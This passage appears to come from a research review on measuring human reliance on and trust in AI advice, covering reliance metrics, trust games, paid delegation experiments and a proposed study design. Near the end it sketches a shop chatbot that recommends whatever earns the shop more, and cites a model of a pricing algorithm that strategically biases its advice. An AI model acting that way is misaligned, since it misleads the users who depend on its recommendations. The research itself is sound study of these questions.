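The standard procedure may change the behaviour it measures, because people answer before they see the AI's advice. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, or may have thought harder about the question than they would have if the AI had answered first. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that such anchoring could explain why their participants followed so little of the AI's good advice. The procedure also differs from how many people use AI at work, where they never write down their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

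Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the case, while others made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. The original study had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first lost less performance from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, but slightly more from failing to distinguish the cases where they should have followed it. Asking for a first answer may therefore make people's reliance look better calibrated than it would be in ordinary use.

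Researchers could avoid giving people a first answer to defend by estimating that answer instead of asking for it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using a model trained on answers that other people gave without AI. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Tejeda and colleagues built a similar model to infer how people rely on advice when they answer only once, and tested it with an image classification task. An estimate can still be wrong about a particular person.

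### Sensible choices with bad outcomes

All of these counts score a decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is unfair to people who choose sensibly. Its example is two identical loan applications that receive the same AI advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

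Some researchers prefer to grade reliance by the person's strategy. By this standard, a person relies appropriately if she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and relies on herself otherwise. For example, if she is right 60 percent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, and her reliance is still appropriate on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

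The ratios have a similar problem. Someone who always followed the AI in Ana and Ben's task would have an RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, yet she would get 80 questions right, more than either of them. If she couldn't tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, she would have no better policy.

A researcher who grades strategies has to decide what information the person should have used. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure. It usually works well, so a beginner who knows only this should leave it on. Experienced photographers know that it can fail in snow, so they override it there. Leaving it on in snow can therefore be sensible for a beginner but careless for an expert.

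Luck should even out over many cases, but individual participants often face only a few that count. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was wrong on eight of each participant's 16 reviews. If people's first answers were right about 55 percent of the time on those eight, each person's RSR is calculated from about four reviews. Someone who keeps a correct answer 70 percent of the time in the long run would keep all four about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time. Researchers can use such scores to compare groups of 100, but can learn little from them about any one person.

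### Advice without a right answer

Researchers need a correct answer to calculate RAIR and RSR, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have a single objectively correct one. If a question has none, such as whether to end a relationship, researchers can observe whether a person takes an AI's advice, but they can't use a correct answer to determine whether the choice was over-reliance.

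Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models make this problem much more common. They note that the few studies of reliance on these models mostly ask people to judge whether factual statements are true. In ordinary use, a person may exchange many messages with a model, and its suggestions can influence how she thinks about a question before she decides on an answer. There is then no clear point at which she has formed her own answer but not yet received advice.

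The advice may also be only partly right. A model may give arguments for two options without choosing between them, or recommend one for bad reasons. If a user accepts the model's argument but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether she has relied on the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text survives in the user's final version, sentence by sentence if necessary, and how this changes during a conversation. These measures would be more detailed than the agreement rate, but they also wouldn't show whether the user was right to keep the text. A lawyer who keeps nine of ten paragraphs has done well only if the one she removed was the one with an invented court case. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also recommend recording whether users check the model's claims, for instance by opening the sources. They mention lawyers who submitted a brief with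 six non-existent citations from a language model. A record of whether the lawyers had looked up the cases would have revealed their over-reliance before anyone knew the citations were false.

One proposal for questions without a right answer is to measure reliance by what happens to the user. Over-reliance would mean using the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and under-reliance would mean failing without the model when using it would have worked. For personal advice, researchers might have to wait days or weeks for the outcome. This approach covers questions that RAIR and RSR can't, but it also makes the problem of bad luck worse. A person may take excellent career advice and still lose her job because the company closes. Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened if she had made the other choice.

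Even when questions have right answers, a more accurate AI makes over-reliance harder to measure, because people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. If an AI is wrong once in 100 questions and a person would have been right on half of those, a researcher needs 200 questions on average to see one case in which the person could keep a right answer despite the AI's wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors. Schemmer and colleagues did something similar by selecting reviews so that an AI with 86 percent accuracy was right on only half of them. But this also changed how much participants should have relied on the AI. A participant who accepted every verdict would have been right 86 percent of the time with the original mix of reviews, but only half the time with the selected ones.

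## Do trust games and reliance measures agree?

A trust game records how much money each person sends to a partner, while a study of a decision aid records when each person followed the AI and when the AI was right. To find out whether the two measures agree, researchers must have the same people do both, or at least use the same AI as the game partner and the decision aid.

### Stock-market advice measured three ways

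Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison so far in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They had 228 people use a simulated AI system for stock-market investments, and compared three common ways of measuring trust: a single question, a longer questionnaire and a trust game. Only the questionnaires registered changes in trust as people used the system. The researchers conclude that trust games can instead measure how reliance changes over time.

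How surprising this is depends on the game, whose rules and stakes the paper's abstract doesn't give. If participants decided how much money to stake on the AI's stock-market advice, as the Shanghai students did with the chatbot Tobi, then the investment was itself a form of reliance on a decision aid and would track reliance almost by definition. The result would be more interesting if the AI was a trustee that could keep the money, because people's bets on whether it would share would then have correlated with their use of its advice.

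The abstract also doesn't mention a separate count of how often participants followed the AI. It lists the game as one of three measures of trust, so the conclusion about reliance may come from the usual distinction between attitudes and behaviour. If so, the study didn't test whether investments agree with another measure of reliance.

It is easier to believe that the questionnaires are more sensitive because a loss lowered the trust ratings given by Tobi's investors, too, more than it lowered their investments. But the questionnaire isn't necessarily the better measure. Asking people about trust right after a loss is likely to get a lower answer, whereas people deciding how much to invest also have to consider what they could win.

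Even if investments do follow reliance, they can't show whether it is appropriate without a record of how accurate the AI was.

### Distrusting a partner and delegating to it

The March 2026 press article *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people were wary of an AI partner but often let the same AI decide for them. In the trust game, one of five games in the experiment, 62 percent of investors trusted ChatGPT with their money, while 74 percent trusted a human. In some versions of the experiment, participants could also hand their own decisions to ChatGPT, and they did so about 40 percent of the time. When the decision was whether to send money to a trustee, 51 percent delegated it, or 55 percent if the other player wouldn't find out.

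The percentages don't prove that people contradicted themselves, even though it looks that way. Trust in ChatGPT was low only compared with trust in humans. More people sent it money than delegated this decision to it, so everyone who delegated might also have been willing to trust it as a trustee. Dvorak and colleagues' main results compare averages, so they don't show whether the people who delegated also sent money. Other researchers could check, because the data are public and participants in one version of the experiment made both decisions.

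The two decisions also involved different risks. A participant who delegated let ChatGPT choose, on her behalf, whether to send 2 units or keep them, so she didn't have to worry that it would keep her money for someone else. She also avoided writing a short justification, which participants had to do for every decision they didn't delegate. Dvorak and colleagues add that people may delegate to avoid blame for a selfish choice. A participant may therefore have delegated without expecting ChatGPT to decide better than she would, as long as she thought it wouldn't do much worse.

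If so, she was probably right. ChatGPT often chose to send the money. Trustees who knew that ChatGPT had made this choice returned an average of 2.35 units, compared with 2.55 when a human had made it. Both averages exceed the 2 units sent, but an investor who would have sent the money anyway got back about 0.2 units less by delegating when ChatGPT also sent it.

Petrova writes that the AI tended to make cooperative and generous choices, and attributes the losses in these games to people who withheld trust. This explanation fits the stag hunt much better than the trust game, where it is misleading because ChatGPT was a poor trustee and investors had good reason to be wary of it. In the stag hunt, a player who cooperates earns 8 units if the other player also cooperates and 1 unit otherwise. A player who doesn't cooperate earns 5 units if the other player cooperates and 4 otherwise. ChatGPT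 always cooperated, so anyone paired with it should have cooperated too. Only 70 percent did, compared with 76 percent of those paired with a human, and each person who didn't cooperate with ChatGPT gave up 3 units.

Being wary of ChatGPT therefore saved people money in one game and cost them money in another. Participants got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn when to be wary. Although the AI was the same, willingness to delegate also varied, from about a quarter of decisions in the stag hunt to more than half of the investment decisions.

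This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to use the trust game to predict reliance. About half of the participants let ChatGPT make the same kind of decision in which others hesitated to trust it. A researcher who saw only the investments would have learned that people trust ChatGPT less than a human, and might have expected them to be reluctant to use it.

### Whether it will share and whether it is right

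Relying on a trustee's willingness to share is different from relying on a decision aid to be right. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues use two stories that show the difference, both about an AI assistant helping someone choose a phone plan. In the first story, the assistant lacks ability, and the plan at the top of its list turns out to have poor reception and too little data. In the second, it lacks integrity because it favours companies that have paid for a high position, and the customer ends up with a more expensive plan than she needed.

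A customer has reason to doubt the next recommendation from either assistant. But the first assistant might still be an excellent trustee in a trust game, because returning money doesn't require skill at choosing phone plans.

Someone who judged every machine perfectly could therefore still invest in one and rely on another. Suppose one program returns half of the tripled money in a trust game but reads only 55 percent of X-rays correctly, while another keeps all the money but reads 95 percent correctly. A doctor who reads 80 percent correctly should send her $10 to the first program and take medical advice from the second. The first program would then rank higher on investment and the second higher on reliance, though both of her choices would be appropriate.

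A real adviser can raise doubts about both its aims and its accuracy. If the doctor learned that the second program's manufacturer earned a fee for every biopsy, she would have to consider both. We might learn more from a trust game about how people treat an adviser with a conflict of interest than about how they treat one that only makes mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which shared values, as well as perceived competence, foster trust between people. People may also use an adviser they have doubts about, and the paper cites studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

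Kim (2018), in *Relation Between Attitudinal Trust and Behavioral Trust*, makes a similar distinction for trust between people. She argues that economic games measure a materialistic kind of trust, which researchers shouldn't expect survey questions about social trust to predict. In her experiment, 260 students first answered questions about how they would divide money with others. Half then played a game in which two players take turns choosing either to end the game and take four-fifths of the pot, or to pass and let the pot double. The others read a story about buying a used car or about a mechanic who recommends replacing a water pump, and rated how likely they would be to go ahead with the purchase or repair.

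Students who cared more about other people's earnings passed more often in the game, with a correlation of 0.22. Among the students who read the stories, those who cared more were hardly more likely to buy the car or replace the pump, with a correlation of 0.06. Accepting a mechanic's recommendation is close to accepting advice from a decision aid, so this difference would fit the idea that games and advice call for different kinds of trust. But with only 130 students in each group, it could easily be due to chance. Kim also treated correlations of up to 0.24 in the stories as negligible, which is higher than the 0.22 in the game. In addition, the students who read the stories had no money at stake.

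### Agreement with other measures of trust

If investments measure trust, they should agree with other measures of trust. Researchers have mostly tested this with human trustees.

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, surveyed Harvard students and had them play a trust game three to four weeks later. Investors could send up to $15, which the experimenters doubled. Those who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who had said one can't be too careful. Of twelve measures of attitudes to trust, only two questions about strangers predicted investment. Past behaviour predicted it somewhat better. Students who more often lent money or possessions to friends, or left their door unlocked, sent more (correlation 0.22).

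This was a weak test of the survey questions because there were only 96 investors, and 71 percent of them sent the full $15, which left little variation to explain. The true difference in the amount sent between people who gave the two survey answers could have been more than $2.

Glaeser and colleagues also used a second paid measure of trust. Students said how much they valued having an experimenter drop an envelope, addressed to them and containing $10, in a public place. Someone who expects a stranger to post the envelope should value this more. Although both measures involved real money, these valuations had a correlation of only 0.16 with investments in the trust game. However, the students met their partners before the trust game, whereas anyone might have found the envelope.

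Carlin, Love and Smith (2017), in *Measures of interpersonal trust*, combined much more data, the survey answers and investments of 2,375 people in seven countries, and found a correlation of 0.11. It was highest in Mexico, at 0.30, and too small to distinguish from zero in South Africa, Spain and one of two American samples. When they compared national averages from 36 countries, the correlation was 0.29, just short of statistical significance.

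Unreliable measurement partly explains why survey answers and investments are only weakly correlated. Carlin and colleagues asked the same people the survey question twice, seven months apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.44. Correcting for this raised the correlation between answers and investments from 0.11 to 0.17. Investments were about as unstable as the survey answers, and correcting for both would raise the correlation to about 0.25. Even then, survey answers would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in investment.

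The correlation rose much more when the survey and the game were about the same people. In part of the Spanish study, both the survey and the game specified the region or political party of the person to be trusted. The correlation between answers and investments averaged 0.40 in that part, compared with 0.05 when neither specified a group. People asked about "most people" may each imagine someone different. Answers about trust in AI may refer to even more varied things, since one person may think of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car. A survey should therefore agree better with a trust game if it asks about the particular machine that will receive the money.

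Other studies suggest the link is real but modest. *Trusting the trust game* reports that investments predicted answers to the General Social Survey question in a representative sample of 1,052 people in the United Kingdom, even after accounting for their choices in dictator and public goods games. Johnson and Mislin compared many trust games in *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?* and found that survey answers were related to investments but not to how much trustees returned. Glaeser and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with a correlation of 0.34 between survey answers and the share that trustees returned.

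These results may not carry over to machines. In a study of 270 Americans, McGrath and colleagues found that people's general tendency to trust others was unrelated to their trust in a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. Their general tendency to trust machines was related to their trust in these systems, at least when the system had performed well. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues collected both survey answers about trust and paid investments in a chatbot, but their main results compare versions of the chatbot and don't include the correlation between the two measures.

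When the amount people invest in a trust game doesn't match their total score on a questionnaire about trust in AI, the mismatch may come partly from the total score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the most common questionnaire with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers didn't fit the original assumption that the whole questionnaire measures a single thing. McGrath and colleagues also found that its questions form two groups, roughly about trust and distrust, though they still consider it a valid measure.

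### Other influences on each measure

A measure of trust also shouldn't vary with anything else, but investments vary with appetite for risk and, in some games, with generosity. When an AI acts for a person, investors may also be reacting to that person's decision to use it. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that people will give up money to reduce the earnings of those who relied on a language model for a task, and that they punish heavier use more. An investor who feels this way might withhold money from ChatGPT's user even if she expected ChatGPT to repay her.

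Dvorak and colleagues' results are consistent with such disapproval but don't establish it. They scored choices across all their games by how much the choices helped the players' earnings. People scored 0.65 when ChatGPT had taken over the other player's decision at random and 0.69 with a human. When the other player could choose whether to delegate, the scores were 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.71 with a human. The gap doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, but half of the increase came from better treatment of players who had decided for themselves. A direct test found no significant difference in generosity between when ChatGPT took over at random and when the other player had delegated.

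People also rely on AI for reasons other than trust, such as to avoid writing a justification. Because such reasons can affect one task and not the other, trust games and reliance measures can disagree even when a person's opinion of the AI is the same in both. The measures can also agree because something other than trust affects both tasks. For example, people who enjoy risk may send more money to a machine and also accept its advice without checking, and the resulting correlation would be little evidence that both tasks measure trust.

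Measuring trust may change how people use an AI. Psychologists call this a question-behaviour effect. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether questions about trust affect how much people depend on AI in later decisions. Playing a trust game before using the AI as an adviser could have a similar effect. For example, someone who had just lost $10 to a program might reject its next diagnosis out of annoyance.

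### Predicting who will rely appropriately

Investments in a trust game would be most useful if they predicted how people will use an AI outside the game. But none of the studies discussed so far has correlated people's investments in an AI with how well the same people decided in each case whether to follow its advice.

The closest evidence uses self-reported trust instead of investments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust didn't predict how people relied on AI. It proposes that the trust people report after one decision should predict their reliance on the next, with high trust leading to over-reliance and low trust to under-reliance. The participants who judged hotel reviews fit this pattern weakly.

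The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests a reason. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its verdict and less likely to use the underlying evidence (the correlation between trust and evidence use was −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who don't check are less likely to notice a wrong answer. If people who report more trust also invest more, those who invest most may also check least.

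It is also unclear which investment should predict reliance. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study were warier of AI than of humans in a single decision, whereas participants in Tan and colleagues' study came to invest more often in AI over repeated rounds. A first investment might best predict how people treat an unfamiliar AI, and a later one how they treat an AI they use every day.

A study of individual differences would need many participants, because researchers can measure a person's discrimination only roughly. In the hotel review experiment, each person disagreed with the AI on only about eight reviews. Suppose people's true discrimination scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. With so few reviews, random error would have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true correlation between discrimination and investment were 0.5, and investments were as stable as those that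 Cloléry and colleagues measured 15 minutes apart, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.2. They would need roughly 200 people to have a good chance of detecting it, about as many as took part in the hotel review experiment.

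## Can a paid task be built that does measure appropriate reliance?

The amount a person sends in a trust game depends on her opinion of the machine, her willingness to take risks, and her generosity. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem with a different task, in which they pay people for correct answers, offer them an algorithm that also does the task, and record when they use it.

The best argument for paid experiments is that the experimenter controls what participants can earn and what they know. If two groups face the same payoffs and only one learns how accurate the algorithm is, a difference in how often they use it comes from the information or from chance. If both groups know the accuracy and only their pay differs, the pay is the likely cause. These causes are harder to separate in records of how people use AI at work, because an employee who ignores the AI may doubt it,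 dislike it or gain nothing by being right.

Irlenbusch includes studies from neighbouring fields only if they meet the standards of experimental economics, such as paying participants and not deceiving them. The rule against deception matters because telling participants that an algorithm is right 90 percent of the time is useless if they suspect a trick. But Irlenbusch warns that people's use of an algorithm doesn't by itself show that their reliance is calibrated, so researchers must also set or measure the algorithm's accuracy.

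Filiz, Judek and colleagues built such a task around share prices in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*. In each of 40 rounds, participants forecast whether a price would rise or fall, and could use an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. Their own forecasts were usually much worse. Someone who always used the algorithm would expect 28 right answers, while someone who guessed in half the rounds and used it in the rest would expect 24. Participants had a financial incentive and saw the result of every round. They became better at judging their own ability, and their aversion to the algorithm decreased.

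### The price of handing over a decision

When people choose between their own answer and an algorithm's, the choice shows which they prefer, but not how strongly. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, used a menu that varied how much participants gained or lost by handing control to an algorithm.

Suppose a right answer pays $10, a participant is right 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. Her own answer is worth $6 on average and the algorithm's is worth $8. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should pay up to $2 to use the algorithm. If she will pay only 50 cents, she undervalues it by $1.50, and if she uses it only when someone pays her a dollar, she undervalues it by $3. If the algorithm were free, a participant who would pay 50 cents and one who would pay $2 would both use it, so their choices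 would look the same.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told some participants, but not others, how well the algorithm performed. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm when doing so cost more than trusting their own judgement. Informed participants still used it too little, so not knowing how well it performed can't fully explain the underuse.

They may also have overrated themselves. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Marie-Pierre Dargnies and colleagues in which managers often refused to delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. Feedback about their errors made them delegate more. A researcher who measures only what people think of the algorithm would miss this, because someone can believe that an algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and still expect to be right more often.

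### A wish to stay in charge

People may also refuse to delegate because they want to make the decision themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested this by offering the same participants both an AI agent and a human agent in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and the other on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

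If the researchers had offered only the AI, they might have concluded that people distrusted it. Suppose a participant expects to be right 60 percent of the time and values making the decision herself as much as another 25 percentage points of accuracy. She will reject any agent, human or AI, that is right less than 85 percent of the time. Comparing her responses to the two agents shows whether she objects to AI in particular, but it doesn't fully separate a wish for control from overconfidence, because someone who overrates herself will also reject both.

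It is also debatable whether this participant relies on the AI too little. Judged by her earnings, she does, because she could have made more. But if she knows what she is giving up and thinks deciding for herself is worth it, better information about the AI won't change her mind. Irlenbusch also acknowledges that people may resist AI on principle, for reasons such as dignity and agency. Researchers should therefore report people's misjudgments of the AI separately from how much money they would give up to keep control.

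The wish for control doesn't always stop people from delegating. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, which describes a project with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, reports that most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximized the average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to predict their choices from earlier ones. This is surprising if people mainly want to control the result, since the second algorithm was supposed to follow their preferences. They may have found the first algorithm's rule easier to understand.

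Another way to deal with the wish for control is to make every participant give it up. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2022), participants tied their earnings to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns, had no strong preference between the two, and were no quicker to lose confidence in the algorithm than in the manager after a mistake. This design compares a human and an algorithm fairly, but it can't show whether people delegate when they should, because everyone has to delegate.

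### Does paying for accuracy improve reliance?

Paying people can change how much they use an algorithm. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, reports that financial incentives undermined the benefits of algorithms in some older experiments, apparently because participants put unproductive effort into their own answers. The same researchers found the opposite in a large experiment.

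In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. After making their own estimates, about two thirds saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed in a tournament. Both kinds of performance-related pay increased reliance on the advice. When participants knew only that the advice came from an AI, paying for individual accuracy raised the weight they gave it by about 0.14 for the first apartment and 0.09 for later ones.

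Participants were right to give the algorithm this extra weight. When the researchers used participants' first estimates and the algorithm's advice to predict the true prices, the best prediction depended almost entirely on the advice. Yet the extra reliance did not reduce participants' final errors by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in each group had given the advice that group's average weight, and in this analysis pay for individual accuracy did reduce errors. The pay therefore probably moved reliance in the right direction on average, but differences in how much weight participants gave the advice obscured the benefit.

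This doesn't show that performance pay makes people better at judging an AI. The algorithm was much more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. For example, participants on fixed pay gave the advice more weight when they read that it also incorporated human expertise, even though that version predicted prices about as well. To find out whether pay improves judgement, the researchers would also have needed to test an algorithm that participants should mostly ignore.

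In a prediction task in *Algorithm Credulity* (Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues, 2024), participants were more likely to follow deficient advice when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. This credulity reduced their expected earnings by 13 percent. Real stakes therefore don't guarantee appropriate reliance. The result also shows why a delegation task isn't enough on its own, since people who dislike handing over a decision may still follow bad advice if they keep the final say.

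### Building the task

A better experiment could combine these methods. Suppose participants look at 120 photographs of birds and say which of two species each one shows. After each answer, they choose whether to keep it or replace it with a program's answer, which they haven't seen. At the end, the researchers pick one photograph at random and pay $10 if the answer the participant chose for it is right.

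The fixed prize removes much of the influence of risk preference. A cautious person and a bold one should both choose whichever answer is more likely to win the $10, because neither option puts more money at risk. In a trust game, every extra dollar sent adds to the possible loss. Participants also can't save effort by using the program, because they always answer first. But answering first may make people attached to their own answer.

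A paid task could vary the program's reliability. Participants would use three programs for 40 photographs each, knowing that the programs are right 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time. The table shows the expected number of right answers for someone who is right 70 percent of the time on her own.

| Policy | 60 percent program | 75 percent program | 90 percent program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
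| Always keep her own answer | 28 | 28 | 28 | 84 |
| Always use the program | 24 | 30 | 36 | 90 |
| Use the program for a random half | 26 | 29 | 32 | 87 |
| Use only the two better programs | 28 | 30 | 36 | 94 |

If the experiment included only the 90 percent program, a participant who uses any program she is offered would look like a perfect judge. Researchers can tell that she isn't because she also uses the 60 percent program. But using three programs makes the experiment longer, and participants may guess that the researchers want them to treat the programs differently.

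Telling participants the AI's accuracy also keeps bad luck from misleading them. Germann and Merkle found that their investors could not separate skill from luck, and even careful observers would struggle to do so from short records. After ten photographs each, a program that is right 60 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of doing at least as well as one that is right 70 percent of the time. After 40 photographs, the chance is still about 20 percent. But people outside the laboratory rarely get a reliable accuracy figure, and this version doesn't test whether participants would find out for themselves how good an AI is. A second version could let participants learn from results, as in the repeated trust games with fixed return rates.

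Participants also need some way to tell when a program is likely to be wrong. Suppose a quarter of the photographs are blurred, and the 75 percent program is right on 85 percent of the sharp ones but only 45 percent of the blurred ones. Our participant is right on 72 percent of the sharp ones and 64 percent of the blurred ones. If she uses the program only for the 30 sharp photographs, she can expect about 32 right answers out of 40, compared with 29.5 if she uses it for 30 photographs chosen at random. This difference lets the researchers measure discrimination, provided that participants know enough about birds and blur to use the clue.

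Before participants choose, the researchers should ask them to estimate how many photographs they and each program will get right, and pay them for accurate estimates. Someone who rejects the program that is 90 percent accurate because she expects to be right 95 percent of the time is overconfident, but if she expects to be right only 70 percent of the time, she has another reason for rejecting it. Drawing attention to accuracy could change participants' choices, so half of them should answer these questions after choosing instead. The researchers should also pay for either the estimates or the choices, selected at random, so that nobody can use one to insure against the other.

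People's beliefs about the odds may not fully explain what they do. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Enrico Diecidue and colleagues in which decision-makers could fail to respond adequately to changes in the probability that a machine's predictions were accurate. Asking participants what they believed the probability was would help show whether they had misunderstood it or had understood it and failed to act on it.

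A second group can be offered a lottery in place of the program, with the same chance of winning the $10. Accepting the lottery means giving up the same control and taking the same risk as using the program. If people accept the lottery more often than the program, they object to something about the program itself. If they reject both, the cause may be overconfidence or a wish for control, and their estimates of their own accuracy help separate the two. Someone who expects to be right 70 percent of the time but turns down a lottery with a 75 percent chance of winning gives up 50 cents on average, by her own estimate, to keep her own answer. A third group, offered a human agent as accurate as the program, would show whether people object to AI in particular. Each comparison needs its own group because people who have just played a lottery may start to see the program as a gamble.

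In a fourth group, participants earn nothing when they replace their answer, and another participant gets the $10 if the program is right. Like Cox's game without repayment, this shows how often people hand something over when they can't profit from it. Those who do may be generous, confused or eager to please the researchers. Researchers can't simply subtract this rate from the first group's rate, but a high rate would suggest that choices in the first group weren't only about accuracy. This design requires more participants and an odd rule that some may misunderstand.

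The instructions for the main group state that the program earns nothing and that the participant's choice affects nobody else. This rules out generosity towards a programmer or another player, self-serving guesses about where the money goes, and the use of AI to avoid blame. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) studied moral decisions with 5,639 participants, who delegated more often to AI than to another person when real donations were at stake. Irlenbusch interprets this as a way to shift responsibility. In *Algorithm Delegation and Responsibility* (Chevrier and Teixeira, 2024), a laboratory experiment on dividing money, participants delegated to humans, rule-based algorithms and AI alike. A private task with birds avoids these motives, but it tells us less about doctors and managers, whose decisions affect others.

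The researchers should score each participant's choices by comparing her expected winnings with what the best policy would have earned her from the same information. They should calculate both from the programs' known accuracy, so that luck doesn't affect the score. Our participant would get eight fewer answers right if she never used the 90 percent program, but only two fewer if she never used the 75 percent program, so the score should reflect the size of the loss. It should also distinguish between losses caused by using a program too often or too rarely and losses caused by using it for the wrong photographs, as the framework of Guo and colleagues does.

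This score requires an estimate of the participant's own accuracy, which is uncertain even after 120 photographs. If she gets 70 percent right, her true accuracy could plausibly be between about 62 and 78 percent, so she might be right to reject the 75 percent program. The 60 and 90 percent programs are clearer tests because both fall outside that range.

Running all these comparisons is expensive. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each, or 1,600 for all four. Most researchers could use a smaller version if they had to rule out only one confound. Even the full version would measure reliance on a program that can fail only by giving a wrong answer.

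### When the AI works for someone else

A trust game is more suitable than the bird task when the main question is whose interests the AI serves. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, explain that game theorists normally define a trust game partly by temptation, meaning that the trustee gains more by betraying the investor than by repaying her. The game leaves out the trustee's ability almost entirely. Research on trust in robots usually focuses on ability and rarely considers what the machine, or anyone behind it, would gain by letting the user down.

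Their example of a self-driving car shows why this is often reasonable. They give each outcome a value that includes feelings such as regret. A driver who trusts the car gets 50 if it works and −100 if it fails. If she drives herself, she gets −50 if she has an accident and the car would have worked, and 30 if she learns that it wouldn't have. If *p* is the probability that the car works, she should trust it when

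50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > −50*p* + 30(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 57 percent. The car's own payoffs can stand for those of its manufacturer, which gets 30 if the car works and −50 if it fails. The manufacturer has no temptation to let the driver down, so she mainly needs to know how reliable the car is.

A seller's agent is different because it may not recommend what it knows is best for the customer. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends one of two washing machines and can tell 95 percent of the time which is better for the customer. The shop earns more on one machine, which is the better choice for half of its customers. If the chatbot always recommends that machine, it is right only half the time. It would still score 95 percent on a test of its ability, which would suggest that customers should follow it. A record of its actual recommendations would show the lower accuracy,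 but not whether the chatbot lacked knowledge or served the shop. The difference matters to a customer who knows which machine earns the shop more, because if a chatbot that serves the shop recommends the other one, she has good reason to listen.

Conflicts of interest can also affect advice within a business. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, uses detailed data on hotel room prices. Changing prices is a burden for the people who set them, which creates a conflict of interest with the algorithm that advises them. In the paper's model, the algorithm therefore strategically biases its recommendations, and people end up setting worse prices. A hotel manager would be wrong to treat each recommendation as an unbiased estimate, even if the algorithm predicted demand well.

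Researchers could study such cases with an AI trustee that plays for another participant, the seller, who keeps whatever the AI doesn't return. They randomly instruct the AI either to treat the buyer fairly or to earn as much as possible for the seller, and they tell the buyer which. They first measure how the AI behaves under each instruction. Suppose it returns half of the tripled money 80 percent of the time under the first instruction and 30 percent under the second, and otherwise returns nothing. A buyer who sends $10 then gains an average of $2 under the first instruction and loses an average of $5.50 under the second.

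Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants sent much less to an AI that supposedly wanted what was best for itself, but without a measured return rate, nobody could say whether they sent too much or too little. Researchers can tell in this task because they measure the return rate. They learn most from how much each buyer changes her investment when the instruction changes. A buyer who sends $10 under both instructions ignores whose interests the AI serves, while one who sends nothing under either misses a profitable deal with the fair version. Generosity is unlikely to explain a large difference between a buyer's two investments, because in both cases the money goes to a seller who didn't choose the instruction.
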